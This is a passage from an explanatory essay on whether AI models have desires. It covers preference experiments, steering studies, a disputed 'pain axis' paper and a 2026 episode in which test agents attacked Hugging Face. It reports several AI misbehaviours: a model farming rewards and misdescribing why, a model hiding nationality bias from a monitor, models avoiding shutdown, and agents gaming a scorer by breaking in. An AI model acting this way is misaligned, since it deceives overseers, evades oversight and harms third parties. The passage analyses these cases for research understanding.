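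If that is right, a statement such as "the assistant likes puns best" may be true in one conversation and false in the next. But the result does not necessarily mean that models have several sets of values, because some models also needed several rankings to compare the populations of cities, which are matters of fact. The largest model that Chawla and colleagues tested has about 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the findings may also be compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that circular preferences become rarer as models get larger.

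An assistant that steadily aims to amuse could also vary its jokes because its estimate of what the user finds funny keeps changing. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. A model that answers £10 for a mug and £6 for a pen should also answer that the person would pay £4 to swap the pen for the mug. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. Because these are judgements about somebody else's preferences, they bear on what the model believes about the user, not on what the model wants.

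### Four rooms full of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with what they did. They first asked three Claude models hundreds of times what they would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 favoured subjects such as AI and creativity. They then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite subjects, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In each of 90 sessions, the model toured the rooms and was then free to choose where to go and what to read.

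With no costs or rewards, Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters per session in its favourite room and about 2 in each of the others. Sonnet 4 read 9.8 in its favourite room, more than half its total. Sonnet 3.7 read 26% of its letters in its favourite room, close to the 25% expected by chance.

To see what the models would give up, Tagliabue and Dung charged 20 coins to enter the favourite room and only 2 to enter the room full of criticism. Opus 4 still read more letters in its favourite room, by 6.0 to 4.0. In other sessions, they paid the models 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the critical one. Opus 4's preference nearly disappeared, at 3.6 letters to 3.3, while Sonnet 4 read more criticism, by 4.6 letters to 2.5. Sonnet 3.7 also switched to criticism, and repeatedly left and re-entered that room to collect coins.

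The agreement between words and behaviour in two of the models is better evidence of a preference than either would be alone. But a tendency to produce text about consciousness could explain both, since a model with that tendency would name the subject when asked and choose letters about it when it could. The prices are also hard to interpret. The models started with 200 coins, and one payment let them read as many letters in a room as they liked. Sonnet 4 didn't seem to understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty. Nobody told the models what the coins were for, either. We therefore can't say how much Opus 4 gave up by paying 20 coins, or whether Sonnet 4 preferred coins to philosophy or just collects whatever a prompt presents as a reward.

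A better test would require the model to reach the goal by doing something it avoids in other settings. Biologists test animals this way, for instance by measuring how much discomfort an animal will accept to reach food. Filling in a tedious form would suit the test only if the model usually left such forms unfinished.

The same researchers gave models a 42-item questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, then repeated it with additions that didn't change the meaning of the questions, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word. The models' answers generally changed. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies a similar check to choices, for example by rewording the description of a medical programme that saves 100 people. Where a model's statements and choices disagree, the choices seem to be the better guide. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment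 and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

### Whether a model will work for what it prefers

Choosing an outcome from a list takes no effort, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work to bring about an outcome they had chosen. They ranked outcomes for seven models using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low. Three other language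 models, which weren't told about the sponsor, judged which version was better.

The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than a prompt that mentioned no outcome. The models could produce better work, though, because when the prompt instead exhorted them to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. This was partly because the models wrote longer texts with rarer words, which the judges tended to like.

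On the action-based account of desire, this is strong evidence that many of the fitted rankings do not describe desires, because a system that wants something should work harder when it believes that good work will help bring it about. The models might not have believed that the sponsor existed, but Zhou and Ackerman partly address this objection. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the work got worse, and judges preferred it to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The models' output therefore depended on the supposed consequences in some cases, though training against harmful requests could have produced that effect without any belief that a sponsor existed.

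The results leave open the possibility that preferences sometimes affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models. An assistant might try harder to make a joke work than to save giant pandas, because training has given it far more practice in tailoring replies to users than in earning money for good causes.

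Effort also matters when somebody else sets the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to do what they have been asked. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were inaccurate, so it needed to average several. The researchers tested each model's measuring separately to work out how well it could have done. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives towers averaging 15 cm, and a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

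This score separates a lack of ability from a lack of persistence, unlike the score in bits for the mouse and the cheese, which is lower for a mouse with a poor sense of smell however hard it tries. Everitt and colleagues found that most models scored below 1. Many measured a block's height carefully when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was only a step towards building a tower. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The researchers tested models available in spring 2025, so the results are out of date, but the method can be applied to any system whose abilities can be measured one by one.

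Persistence can be misleading too. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took before answering, but they warn that a language model may repeat an action because it is stuck in a loop. The same might be true of an assistant that makes ten puns in a row.

### Rival motives

A system may persistently pursue an outcome with a different motive from the one an observer assumes. For example, the models that sometimes avoided shutdown in tests in 2025 may not have been trying to survive, since clearer instructions changed the result.

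*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* uses animal behaviour to show how to test rival explanations of apparent deception. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct. A dog might whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may have learned that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs to go out. If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, that is some evidence of a learned reflex. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because she thinks her opponent will believe her, and she stops if she learns that he has seen her cards.

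Researchers can change a language model's circumstances far more easily than a dog's, since they can rewrite the prompt and run the model again. But the model may treat the new prompt as a part to play. If researchers tell the model that its user hates jokes and it becomes solemn, it may have changed its belief about what would please the user, or it may be playing a solemn assistant. A safer test lets the model discover the user's taste from the conversation and varies details that don't suggest a particular character.

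### What a model's own explanation is worth

A simpler method would be to ask the assistant why it made the joke, or to read its chain of thought. The diaries that Tagliabue and Dung collected show how this can go wrong. In one session, Sonnet 4 earned 1,162 coins by repeatedly triggering the reward for the room of critical letters. It wrote that there was "something almost magnetic" about confronting its critics, although by then it had stopped reading the letters. Its explanation left out the coins, the only thing it was still getting from the room. In other sessions, Sonnet 4 clearly described exploiting the reward, so its reports were not always wrong.

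Training can also teach a model not to mention something that influences its output. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself to decide on. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. Nationality affected the decisions, but a reader of the summaries would have seen only criticisms of the applicants. The model might have planned this, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people.

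For these reasons, it is a mistake to read a chain of thought as a transcript of thinking. Much of the network's computation never appears in the text. The name "chain of thought" encourages the mistake, and McDermott made a similar complaint about calling a piece of code "UNDERSTAND".

A model's chain of thought can still help people predict what it will do, even if the text isn't a thought. The model generates its answer from text that includes the chain of thought, much as a shopper uses a list to decide what to buy. Current models are much less capable on complicated tasks when they can't write out intermediate steps, and the most sophisticated known cases of deception by models involved written reasoning. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test, a supervisor would be unwise to ignore this just because the words may not be its true thoughts. Future models may need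 to write less down, or may reason in a form that people can't read, so the absence of a plan from the chain of thought may become weaker evidence that the model has none.

Researchers can also test whether a particular sentence in the chain of thought affected the replies. Suppose the assistant writes "a joke might lighten the mood" in its chain of thought and then jokes in 80 out of 100 replies. Researchers could delete that sentence and have the assistant write its replies again. If it still jokes 80 times, the sentence reflected a tendency to joke but did little to produce the jokes. If it jokes only 20 times, the sentence helped produce them.

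When an agent can act, observers can compare what it does with what it says. In a conversation, a model's statement that it wants to amuse and its jokes are both only text. A coding agent that says it wants the tests to pass can fix the code or rewrite the tests, and its choice shows whether "pass" meant in practice that the code works or only that the tests succeed.

### Behavioural evidence from weakest to strongest

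1. One striking reply, such as the line about the Python and its tail. This can't exclude luck, a cue from the user, or a sentence copied from the training text.
2. The system's statement that it wants something, or its explanation of what it did. Training may have made those words likely whatever caused the behaviour, and the real influence may be missing.
3. Consistent choices between described outcomes. These make random answering unlikely, but the ranking may have no effect on what the system does when it has to work for an outcome.
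4. Agreement between what the system says it likes and what it does when free to choose. A habit of producing text on certain subjects could explain both.
5. Giving something up, or making more effort, to get the favoured outcome. The system may have misunderstood the cost or been indifferent to it, or it may be following an instruction to try hard.
6. Behaviour that fits one goal and not its rival in a situation that separates them, where the system has evidently noticed the change. This excludes the rival but not goals that nobody thought to test, as the wall in CoinRun remained possible until the agent ran through it.
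7. Success in several such tests, in unfamiliar conditions and by different means, such as an assistant that turns from puns to understatement to a well-timed silence as each user requires. A simple habit is then very unlikely. Another goal may still fit all the tests, and two systems that pass them all may work quite differently inside.

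## Whether an internal state produces the behaviour

Two assistants could both switch from puns to understatement to suit the user, even if only one has an internal state directed at amusing the user. If they behave alike in every test, researchers can tell them apart only by studying their activations. The three main methods are reading a state, adding to it and removing it.

### Reading, steering and removing

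Imagine a tiny network that holds just two numbers as it finishes an answer. The number *r* is 1 if the repair worked and 0 if it did not. The number *l* is 1 if the user laughed at the last joke and 0 otherwise. The network ends with a pun whenever this score is above zero:

pun score = 3*r* + 0 × *l* − 1

A probe can predict from the two numbers whether the user laughed and be right every time, because it only has to copy *l*. But the network multiplies *l* by zero, so it doesn't use this information. If a researcher changes *l* from 1 to 0 after a successful repair, the score stays at 2 and the assistant puns as before.

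According to The Decoder's article *Philosopher David Chalmers*, probes mostly show that a state carries information. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the activations, with a strength *c*:

new activations = old activations + *c* × *v*

Suppose a second network has the pun score 3*r* + 2*l* − 4. After a successful repair, raising *l* from 0 to 1 moves the score from −1 to 1 and a pun appears, so this network does use the information about laughter.

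Steering can mislead when two things usually occur together. Suppose 45 of 50 users laughed when the repair worked, and only 5 of 50 when it failed. A probe that used only *r* would predict laughter correctly for 90 of the 100 users. A researcher who took the probe's direction to mean "the user laughed" could steer the first network along it and get more puns, but the edit would have changed what the network registered about the repair.

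Removal takes a direction out of the activations altogether. If *v* has length 1, the calculation is

new activations = old activations − (old activations · *v*) × *v*

so that (3, 4) becomes (3, 0) when *v* is (0, 1). If the behaviour stops, the network needed something in that direction. If it continues, the network may never have used the direction, or it may hold the same information somewhere else. Steering shows what a state can do when somebody forces it on the network, while removal is a better guide to what the network depends on in ordinary use. The user who says that the assistant joked *because* it wanted to amuse is making a claim about ordinary use.

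### What would make a state a desire

Philosophers have already proposed tests of this kind for belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four criteria. Internal states should mostly match the facts (accuracy) and fit together (coherence), so that a system confident that it is raining is not also confident that it is dry. They should also take the same form whatever the subject (uniformity), and the system should act on them (use).

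Uniformity and use carry over to desires, but accuracy does not, because an empty fridge doesn't make a desire for beer mistaken. Coherence carries over only loosely, since people often want both to stay up late and to feel rested in the morning.

On the action-based account of desire, five findings together would entitle researchers to call a state in the assistant a desire to amuse:

- They can read the state from the activations.
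- Changing it changes what the assistant pursues, and not just the words it uses.
- It combines with information to select new means. Strengthening it should produce puns for a user who likes puns and understatement for one who doesn't.
- It holds across contexts, so that the same state is at work in conversations about code and about soup.
- It lasts long enough to guide a plan, for example from the set-up of a joke to the punchline.

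Whether researchers can read an internal state depends on their tools as well as on the system, since a desire might exist before anyone knew how to find it. The most informative test is whether the state leads the system to select new means. A thermostat's setting is readable, lasts for years and changes the temperature that the heating maintains, but it only ever works by switching the heating on and off. Likewise, a direction that makes puns more likely for every user is probably a habit of punning rather than a desire to pun.

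### A target that researchers could move

An early experiment of this kind used a network that guides a mouse through mazes towards cheese. The network came from Langosco and colleagues' research on misgeneralised goals, and was trained with the cheese always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found eleven channels (map-like sheets of activations) that tracked where the cheese was. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went without moving the cheese.

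The mouse still had to find its way through the walls to the new place, so the edited state combined with information about the maze, which a habit of turning right would not do. But the edit may have changed something closer to a belief than a desire. If a hungry man is tricked into thinking his sandwich is in the next room, he walks there, but his desire for the sandwich hasn't changed. To change the desire, researchers would have to make the mouse seek something other than cheese while its map still showed the cheese in the right place.

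Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may be impossible to undo. The agent had no built-in planner, but probes of its internal states could predict how it would later move across particular squares and push boxes off them. When the researchers edited these states, the agent's route changed to match the edits. The agent also played better when given extra time to compute before moving, and this ability appeared in training at about the same time as the plans.

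These states resemble intentions in Bratman's sense because they settle a course of action in advance and last long enough to guide later steps. They also depend on the layout of each level. But the experiment covers only one game, and finding the network's plan for getting a box to a square does not show what in the network makes it favour having boxes on squares.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a language model writing verse. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it" and examined its activations before it began the second. A feature for "rabbit" was already active, and the model ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they put in a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

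The model therefore chose the earlier words of the line to suit a word it had not yet written. Someone could look for similar planning in the assistant's pun by checking whether a feature for "tail" was active before the assistant wrote "Your Python". If it was, the assistant would have had a short-lived intention to end with the tail, rather than reaching the pun by accidental word association. This would not explain why it had that intention, which could have come from a habit of punning, a wish to amuse or a wish for approval.

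### Traits and emotions

Other researchers look for lasting dispositions. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, compared a model's activations under instructions to show a trait with its activations under instructions to avoid it. The difference gave a direction for traits such as sycophancy, and steering the model along the sycophancy direction made its answers more sycophantic on many subjects.

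Such a direction holds up well across contexts, but a trait doesn't have to include a goal. A waiter may flatter customers to get tips, to avoid quarrels or because he has always talked that way. The direction might also select a character who flatters, as the persona selection model would suggest. A "humour vector" that produced puns for every user would be evidence about the assistant's manner. It would start to look like a desire to amuse only if steering with it also made the assistant pay more attention to what each user found funny.

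In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigate why Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes appears to react emotionally. They find internal representations of the 171 emotion concepts they study, but do not conclude that Claude feels the emotions. Using an emotion concept doesn't require feeling the emotion. A novelist needs a concept of jealousy to write a jealous husband, and uses it whenever he appears, without being jealous of anyone. An emotion concept also needn't come with an aim. A representation of fear would count as part of a desire only if it made the model try to avoid the thing feared, by whatever means were available.

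*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* studies language models that researchers trained with rewards and punishments in a maze described in emotionally neutral terms. The researchers extracted a direction associated with punished runs and tested it on tasks unrelated to mazes. It made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and steering with it made the models describe themselves negatively. The researchers interpret the direction as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, one that was already present before the maze training.

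If it is right to attribute goals to a model, something in the model must function as those goals. But a model trained on millions of stories must also be able to represent that things are going badly for *somebody*, just as a sports commentator can tell that a team is losing without wanting it to win. Negative self-reports could come from either kind of state, so a useful test would be whether strengthening the state makes the model change its methods when a task is going badly.

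### How researchers found a "pain axis"

The dispute over a "pain axis" in the autumn of 2026 shows how much it matters what researchers call a direction. The research concerns desire as well as feeling, because a creature in pain usually wants it to stop.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wrote 200 sentences. Half described pain in a broad sense that included grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. The other half described fear, anger, bad news, harmless bodily sensations or nothing in particular. Each ended with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activations at that point in 25 models whose weights are public. They then calculated

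*v* = (average activations for pain) − (average activations for the rest)

and removed from *v* the main patterns that accounted for half of the variation among the sentences without pain.

In the typical model, a randomly chosen painful sentence scored higher on the direction than a randomly chosen other sentence about 98 times in 100, on sentences the researchers had held back. Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the procedure with word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers for single words, with no network to process the sentence. With these, the painful sentence scored higher between 84 and 88 times in 100, so much of the success comes from painful sentences using different words.

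The pain direction can look more or less distinct from other bad states, depending on how researchers build it. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, its similarity to the direction for negative emotion was only 0.21 when the researchers built it by subtracting angry and fearful sentences, which pushes the two apart. The similarity rose to 0.77 when they measured both directions against neutral sentences. They argue that pain shares a large component with other unpleasant states and has a smaller one of its own, and their figures support that.

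The researchers next steered the models with the direction while giving them bland sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. At low strength, the models wrote about feeling trapped or confused. As the strength increased, they called themselves failures, worthless and unloved, and at the highest, most of them produced repetition or nonsense. The models rarely mentioned bodies.

In *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, Salvaggio (2026) finds this unsurprising because the researchers had defined pain partly by grief, humiliation and failure. He compares the work with a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and its model began to answer as if it were the bridge, though nobody concluded that it was. Tom's Guide's *An AI ‘torture chamber’ went viral* reports a cruder demonstration by the developer Lynn Cole,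 who says she ran a similar steering program with texts about constipation instead of pain, and the chatbot complained that it could not pass stool. Nobody has independently checked her account, but it illustrates why a steered model's complaints are poor evidence that it has the condition it complains of.

### Whether the models sought relief

Besides looking at complaints, Tagliabue and colleagues gave steered models a choice between two buttons and told them what each would do. One might relieve the model's pain but delete the user's photos of their children, while the other worked a switch connected to nothing. The model chose by writing a button's name, and no photos existed. The researchers used three versions of the model Qwen 2.5, which they had first trained to stop replying that an AI has no feelings.

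Without steering, the two larger versions chose a harmful button in at most 4% of trials. With steering, they chose it in 25 to 71%, depending on the harm. They were much more likely to choose it again if the button had secretly left the steering on than if it had turned the steering off. This looked like a desire for relief, and lame chickens and arthritic rats take painkillers in a comparable way. Correio do Estado's *Após alerta de especialistas, estudo aponta que IA pode sentir dor* gives the paper's original title, which ended "and Act to Relieve It", and treats the trick-button result as proof that the models were trying to end real discomfort.

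After further controls, the results no longer supported that conclusion. When the researchers steered the middle-sized model in random directions, turning off the steering made a difference of 52 percentage points to repeated choices, nearly as much as the 58 points for the pain direction. The model was responding to whether anything was disturbing its activations. When choosing relief had no drawback and the other button did nothing, the model chose relief in 56% of trials with pain steering and 86% with no steering. A system that wanted relief should have chosen it more often when it was in pain. A button that only deleted the photos was also chosen more often than one that deleted them and offered relief, by 75% to 55%.

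The researchers withdrew the claim about relief and changed the title to end "and Act on It".

The direction seems to draw the model to the name of the harmful button whatever the question, rather than make it want to do harm. A desire to do harm could explain the steered model's choices, since it chose to delete its own weights as often as the photos, and when it had to delete either the photos or the user's spam, it chose the photos in 94% of trials. But when the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never consistently said that the harmful one was better. A model that preferred harm would name the harmful button as better and the other as worse.

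The effect is still specific enough to need an explanation. Under the same steering, the model answered simple two-option questions correctly 99.6% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to choose. It chose to delete the photos rather than turn on a lamp in 83% of trials with the pain direction, compared with 10% for a direction built from sad sentences and 7% for one built from fearful ones. Of 100 random directions, no more than five matched the pain direction in any of the four comparisons where the researchers tried them all. But the effect also depended on the strength of the steering. At half the strength, most choices barely changed. At one and a half times the strength, the model chose to delete the photos in 40% of trials if that button came first in the list and 71% if it came second.

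Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the steering disrupts the model's avoidance of harm. They also mention passive coping, in which an animal that cannot escape pain gives up and fails to use an exit even when there is one. Passive coping does occur in animals, but using it to explain the model's behaviour requires a separate prediction. If seeking relief is evidence of pain and not seeking it is evidence of hopeless pain, no result of the button test could count against pain.

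There is little sign that the direction has the same effect in ordinary use. It became active without steering in 140 conversations where a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model, but the model never chose the button that only deleted photos, despite 560 opportunities. Removing the direction did not change the replies of 24 of the 25 models. This is weak evidence, because the models had shown no distress that removal could reduce. The exception was the small model Gemma 2 2B. When told "You think nothing. You feel nothing", it answered, "That's a good one!" It treated abuse as comedy in 26 of 100 conversations with both versions of the pain direction removed, and in none before the removal.

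The direction meets some of the standards for a desire, since it is readable, appears in many contexts and changes choices when someone steers with it. But no one has shown that it selects means to any end, including relief, the end that the word "pain" suggests.

### Whose pain it would be

The researchers also asked whether the direction responds only to the model's own troubles or to anyone's. They scored 420 short conversations in standard deviations from the average. Those where a user mistreated the model averaged +0.43, and those where the user was suffering averaged −0.60, lower than small talk. Descriptions of the user's physical pain, such as a broken arm, scored lowest, at −1.43. The wording might explain part of this difference, but when the user aimed almost the same insults at themselves instead of at the model, the average fell from +0.58 to +0.12.

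Salvaggio proposes that the direction represents the first-person position of whoever is about to speak. An insult attacks the next speaker, while a mention of the other person's broken arm does not. The third version of the paper reports relevant tests. The researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant did the insulting, and took the activations from the point where the user was about to reply. They also told the model it was someone or something else, such as a talking teapot, and presented each conversation as dialogue between two characters in a book.

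| Version of the conversations | Harm to the one about to reply | The other speaker's suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Roles swapped | +0.46 | −0.52 |
| Model told it is a teapot | +0.59 | −0.68 |
| Characters in a book | +0.24 | −0.30 |

The pattern hardly changes when the victim is the user or a teapot, and it weakens when the model is neither the target nor the next speaker. Salvaggio's reading predicts both results. Tagliabue and colleagues agree that the results fit it but don't consider the matter settled, because they can't tell whether a model that has been called a teapot represents itself as one. Until someone finds out, calling the state "the model's own pain" assumes that it belongs to the model.

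### When a label exceeds a result

The direction separates first-person sentences about being hurt, in a broad sense, from other sentences, and it rises when someone has just attacked whoever speaks next. "Pain axis" is shorter than an accurate name would be, but it also suggests other things people know about pain, including that it feels bad and that those who have it want it to stop. The paper says it has not shown that the state is conscious.

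Each retelling added something. *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* (McRae, 2026) reported the first version's claim under a headline that attributes both a feeling and a motive to the models. The headline of *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026) describes the models deleting a user's family photos, though Lake's summary adds that the study does not show that AI can suffer. In late September a programmer used the published method to build an "AI torture chamber", and according to Salvaggio, some people reportedly sent its creator death threats. Both critics who objected to the cruelty and admirers who enjoyed it could take the name literally.

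McDermott's advice to call a program's main loop "G0034" until a more descriptive name is justified would have helped here. The finding that steered models choose free relief *less* often would be an ordinary fact about the direction if it had a neutral name, but calling it "pain" makes the finding puzzling and seems to require a special kind of pain to explain it.

Labels can also fail in the opposite way, when a feature does not respond to what its label names. Before building their own direction, Tagliabue and colleagues looked at features that other researchers had labelled using sparse autoencoders. Of seven features whose labels mentioned pain, only one became active on their painful sentences, and only in one or two of the fifteen comparisons. Yet the models completed all twenty sentences about physical injury with the word "pain", so the information was present, either in a feature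 with another label or spread across many features.

### The missing answer key

Researchers could settle more of these arguments if they had systems whose goals they already knew. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why such examples are scarce in the case of deception. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice also misleads people, but it is probably carrying out a trained response without aiming to influence what Alice believes. A detector that catches this model every time may have learned to recognise that response, and a model with a real plan to deceive might have nothing similar inside.

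Even when developers try to train a goal into a model, they know only what they rewarded, so it is still hard to tell whether that goal produces the behaviour. If they reward an assistant each time it makes someone laugh, it might acquire a desire for laughter, a desire for reward, or a large stock of jokes with good rules for when to tell each one.

Researchers could test their methods for finding goals by using a program that has a goal written into its code. They could train a network to imitate the program, or hide the code, and see whether the methods recover the goal from the activations. Success would show that the methods can find a goal of that kind, though a language model may not store its goals in a similar form.

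The other remedy is to test a prediction that follows from the label. If a state is a desire to amuse, strengthening it should change how the assistant behaves with a new user and a kind of joke that wasn't used to find the state. The researchers should write down the expected result first. The button experiment was valuable because it tested such a prediction. If the steered state was pain, steered models should have taken free relief more often than unsteered ones. They took it less often, which reading activations could not have revealed.

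### Findings that would count for and against

The strongest support for the internal-state view would come from an experiment that changed the assistant's aim but not its information. Researchers would need to find a state that represents the user's amusement as an outcome and is active before the joke begins, then change it to represent the user's reassurance instead. If the assistant then comforted a nervous user, gave a confident one a plain summary of the tests, and tried something else when its first attempt failed, it would be pursuing a new aim with the same knowledge. If researchers removed the state altogether, the assistant should stop suiting its jokes to people but still be able to write a joke on request.

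None of the experiments on language models has gone that far. The rhyming experiment comes nearest, since the model found a new way to reach a new final word, but that goal lasted for only one line.

Several results would count against the claim that the assistant has such a desire. Strengthening the supposed state might produce puns for everyone, including people who hate them. The states behind jokes about code and jokes about soup might have nothing in common. Or researchers might trace a series of well-judged jokes to thousands of narrow rules, like those that seem to choose the Othello network's moves, none of which represents a user being amused. Failing to find the state would be much weaker evidence, since the labelled features missed pain in models that could clearly write about it.

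That last discovery would also raise a problem for the internal-state view. The assistant would be adapting its methods to each user as successfully as anyone who wants to amuse people, so an interpretivist would say that it wants to amuse them. Representationalists would have to reply that it wants nothing. If neuroscientists then found that human wit also worked by narrow rules, representationalists would have to say the same of comedians or stop requiring an internal state.

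## Whether the language of wanting informs or misleads

Most people who write about an AI system can't examine its activations, but they still have to choose words for what it did. In August and September 2026, people argued publicly about that choice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how their test's scorer worked, not by stealing answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both nonprofit research groups.

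### The quarrel over "civilizations"

On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the attack in what he called plain English. He described three "civilizations" of agents that rose and fell in turn, and compared two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He also wrote that agents became "giddy with excitement" and that some of them died.

Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes the defence Patel added after critics objected. He saw no value in refusing to use "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" to describe behaviour that made no sense without those ideas. If an alien species behaved this way, he wrote, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization.

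The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". In his view, agents carry out their programming, "just as water finds its way down a slope", and do not feel, think or want anything. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints Seth's three reasons for thinking the wording matters: it distracts people from OpenAI's lax testing arrangements, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

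"There's no evil intent," Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, wrote in a post that Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* quotes. He said the agents were solving the kind of problem that their developers had repeatedly trained them to score well on. He thought this training resulted from a race between companies in which security gets in the way.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research but took no part in the investigation, told Axios that the agents aren't human but that it is "extremely hard to talk about what went on" without human terms. He said earlier cheating by AI systems looked like students peeking at an answer sheet, while this looked more like a whole class breaking into the teacher's office to rewrite their answers.

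In his Cybernetic Forests essay, Eryk Salvaggio objects to the word "rogue" because it hides the engineers' decisions about safeguards and monitoring. Nobody typed an instruction to attack Hugging Face, but he compares the system to a pinball machine for words and thinks the engineers who built it should know how its levers interact.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) replied that people can predict what agents do much better by describing them in human-like terms than by calling them "stochastic parrots", and that describing them this way does not excuse anyone.

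Where people work does not explain which side they take on this language. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) cites two philosophers at Google DeepMind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to drop loaded words like "suicide" for what agents do. Henry Shevlin warns of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", because someone who thinks of a system as a mere tool will expect it to be more passive and less clever than it is.

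The essayist Rao, writing with AI assistance, takes a position between these extremes. He borrows an example from James Thurber's story about Walter Mitty, who imagines himself commanding a Navy hydroplane while he drives his car. The car is real and has something in common with a hydroplane, but Mitty imagines the rest. Similarly, an agent that uses up its budget on an experiment that can only help others has something in common with a soldier who gives up his life. A writer who calls the agent's act a sacrifice may then also attribute loyalty and fear of death to the agent, though there is no evidence of either. Rao thinks critics can go too far in the other direction by arguing that because each technical failure was ordinary, nothing interesting happened among the agents.

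### What a parcel company wants

The two sides were often answering different questions, such as which description best predicts what a system will do, what caused its behaviour, or who is responsible for the harm.

Goedecke observes that people say Amazon "wants" something even if no individual at Amazon wants it. Such a statement establishes little, as an invented example shows. A parcel company pays its drivers a bonus for every parcel they deliver within the hour, and the drivers speed. Someone who assumes that the company wants fast deliveries can predict that its drivers will skip their breaks before Christmas and that the company will promote the fastest drivers.

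Now suppose the bonus is large enough to make drivers speed, but only because somebody mistyped a number in a spreadsheet. The predictions are as good as before, but anyone who wants to stop the speeding needs to know about the spreadsheet. Or suppose a safety inspector had warned the directors and they ignored her. This changes neither the predictions nor the reason the drivers speed, but it makes the directors more to blame when a van hits a cyclist.

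Companies differ from AI models in two relevant ways. A company is made up of people who want things, so a statement about what it wants can often be traced to what one of them wants. A company can also pay compensation, whereas software, as Roberts points out in *Why AI Isn't Conscious*, can neither pay for the harm it causes nor go to prison. The cyclist can therefore learn whom to sue from the statement that the company wanted fast deliveries, but not from the statement that a model wanted a high score.

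### Prediction, cause and blame in the Hugging Face case

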